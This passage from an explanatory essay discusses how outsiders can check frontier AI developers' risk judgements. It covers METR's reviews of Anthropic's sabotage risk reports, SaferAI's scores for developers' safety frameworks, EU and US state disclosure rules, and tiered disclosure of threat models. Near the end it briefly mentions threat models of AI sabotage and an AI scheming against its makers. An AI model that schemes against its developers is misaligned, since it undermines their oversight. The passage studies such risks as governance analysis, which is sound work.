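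Much of the trouble came from a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected to the structure of the argument, which left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. METR (2026) repeated that objection in an updated review that allowed for the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

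METR also judged the risk "very low" in that case, but it relied on different evidence, so the agreement doesn't mean that it had reproduced Anthropic's judgement. Some of that evidence became available only after the model's release, when Anthropic had already made its decision. A lack of reported incidents helps in judging a model already in use, but a company can't have that evidence before it releases a new one.

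METR's reviews don't cleanly test whether a new panel would reach the same judgement as Anthropic, because METR knew Anthropic's conclusion before it started. A better test would give two outside teams the threat model and the evidence without the conclusion, and have each team rate the risk before seeing the other's rating. The teams would also need to agree on what the ratings mean, since METR called the risk "low" in the summary of its 2025 review and "very low" in the main text.

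METR has since tried to make its position more independent. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of several companies, which had no right under the agreements to approve the industry-level publication. METR still cautions that it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### How developers' frameworks score

These reviews test single judgements, whereas *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* looks at the general rules that twelve companies have published for making such judgements. The raters, all from SaferAI, scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

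Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices that others already use.

Risk modelling is one of three parts of the risk identification dimension, along with classifying known risks and looking for unknown ones. The median score on that dimension was 16%, and a company that combined the best practices would score 47%. In the next dimension, risk analysis and evaluation, the raters wanted companies to state the greatest risk they would accept, as a probability and a severity, and to use risk modelling to show that their safeguards would keep the risk below that limit. The median score on this dimension was 17%, and no company reached 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate.

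Unless a developer states how much risk it will accept, outsiders can't check whether its risk estimate justifies a release. Suppose two assessors agree that a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. They may still disagree about whether that risk is acceptable. If the developer has committed only to avoiding "unacceptable" risk, neither assessor has grounds to say it has broken that commitment.

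Developers can also promise in a framework to consult experts without promising that anyone will validate the finished threat model. Consultation happens while the model is still being built. If the modellers of the phishing attack asked a security specialist how often defences fail, they could truthfully say they had consulted an expert, even if she never saw that they had left out stolen passwords. To validate the model, she would need to see its final structure, the numbers and how they combine, and be free to report that the model is inadequate. METR's reviews are closer to validation, though Anthropic chose the reviewer and supplied most of the evidence.

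The scores measure only what companies have written down, so a careful company with a vague document would score worse than one that makes strong promises and ignores them. The raters also had to use subjective judgement, and one of them, Siméon Campos, helped to write the standard behind the criteria. But they published a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so a company can point to the exact entry it disputes.

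### What the law requires in writing

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Measure 3.3, signatories must model systemic risks using methods that are at least "state of the art". Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define the phrase and that experts don't agree on what qualifies. One developer might submit a short written scenario and another a Bayesian network with hundreds of probabilities, and both could claim to meet the standard.

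Measure 3.3 doesn't require developers to publish the resulting threat model. Signatories report their risk analysis to the EU's AI Office, and the Code's separate transparency rules ask them to publish summaries where the public needs these to assess or reduce the risk. Developers can remove details that would weaken security or reveal sensitive commercial information. EU officials may therefore be able to examine a threat model that outside researchers never see.

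California's Senate Bill 53 makes more information public. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. But a summary needn't contain the steps or the numbers behind the assessment, and developers may redact it to protect trade secrets or public safety.

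The law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, which gives developers a reason to write vaguely. A company can clearly break a promise to pause development if a model passes a certain test, but it can hardly break a statement that it "may consider" a pause. The SaferAI raters found such language in most of the frameworks and note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

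Illinois' Senate Bill 315 adds an audit requirement. An audit can help even if the public never sees the threat model, because at least one outsider checks the company's work. How much it helps depends on the audit's scope. An auditor who checks only whether staff followed the written procedure could approve a risk judgement based on a badly flawed threat model, as long as the right people had signed the judgement. To test the judgement itself, the auditor would need the threat model, the evidence and enough expertise to redo the estimate.

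### Reasons for secrecy, and disclosure in tiers

Anthropic (2025) said it removed some passages from its pilot report because they would increase the risk of misuse, and others because they would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. A good threat model for biological weapons identifies the step that stops most attackers, which is also what an attacker would most like to know. An honest account of a model's abilities may have to explain how the company trained it, and competitors could use that information.

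Publishing a detailed threat model of AI sabotage also carries an unusual risk, because future models may learn from it. METR suggested that developers consider removing from training data discussions of how an AI system might scheme against its makers, so that a model would have to work out such strategies for itself.

METR thought Anthropic's redactions to the pilot report were small and reasonable, but some of them covered the estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and some of the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. METR relied partly on this information when it agreed that the conclusion also applied to Opus 4.1, so the public can't fully repeat that step. Unreleased models are a bigger obstacle, because outsiders can't try them. The August 2026 report covers one called Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than anything Anthropic sells.

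Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which different audiences see different amounts of detail. The public might get the structure of the model and the conclusion, vetted researchers the full set of estimates, and a regulator everything. Anthropic did roughly this with the pilot report, marking each redaction in the public version and giving the complete text to METR and its own technical staff.

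Tiered disclosure is easier with a model that has separate parameters than with a long argument in prose, because the developer can withhold one dangerous number and publish the rest. But readers can work out the withheld number if the developer also publishes an exact total. If the published steps multiply to 2% and the total is 0.5%, the withheld number is 25%. If the developer instead says the total is between 0.1% and 1%, readers learn only that the withheld number is between 5% and 50%.

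A regulator could test whether outsiders can repeat a developer's risk judgement by giving the full threat model to two vetted panels, withholding the developer's own figures, and publishing how far apart the panels' answers were. The public, which can't run this test itself, would learn the result without learning how to carry out an attack. But it would have to trust whoever chose the panels, and it would have less reason to if the developer chose them.
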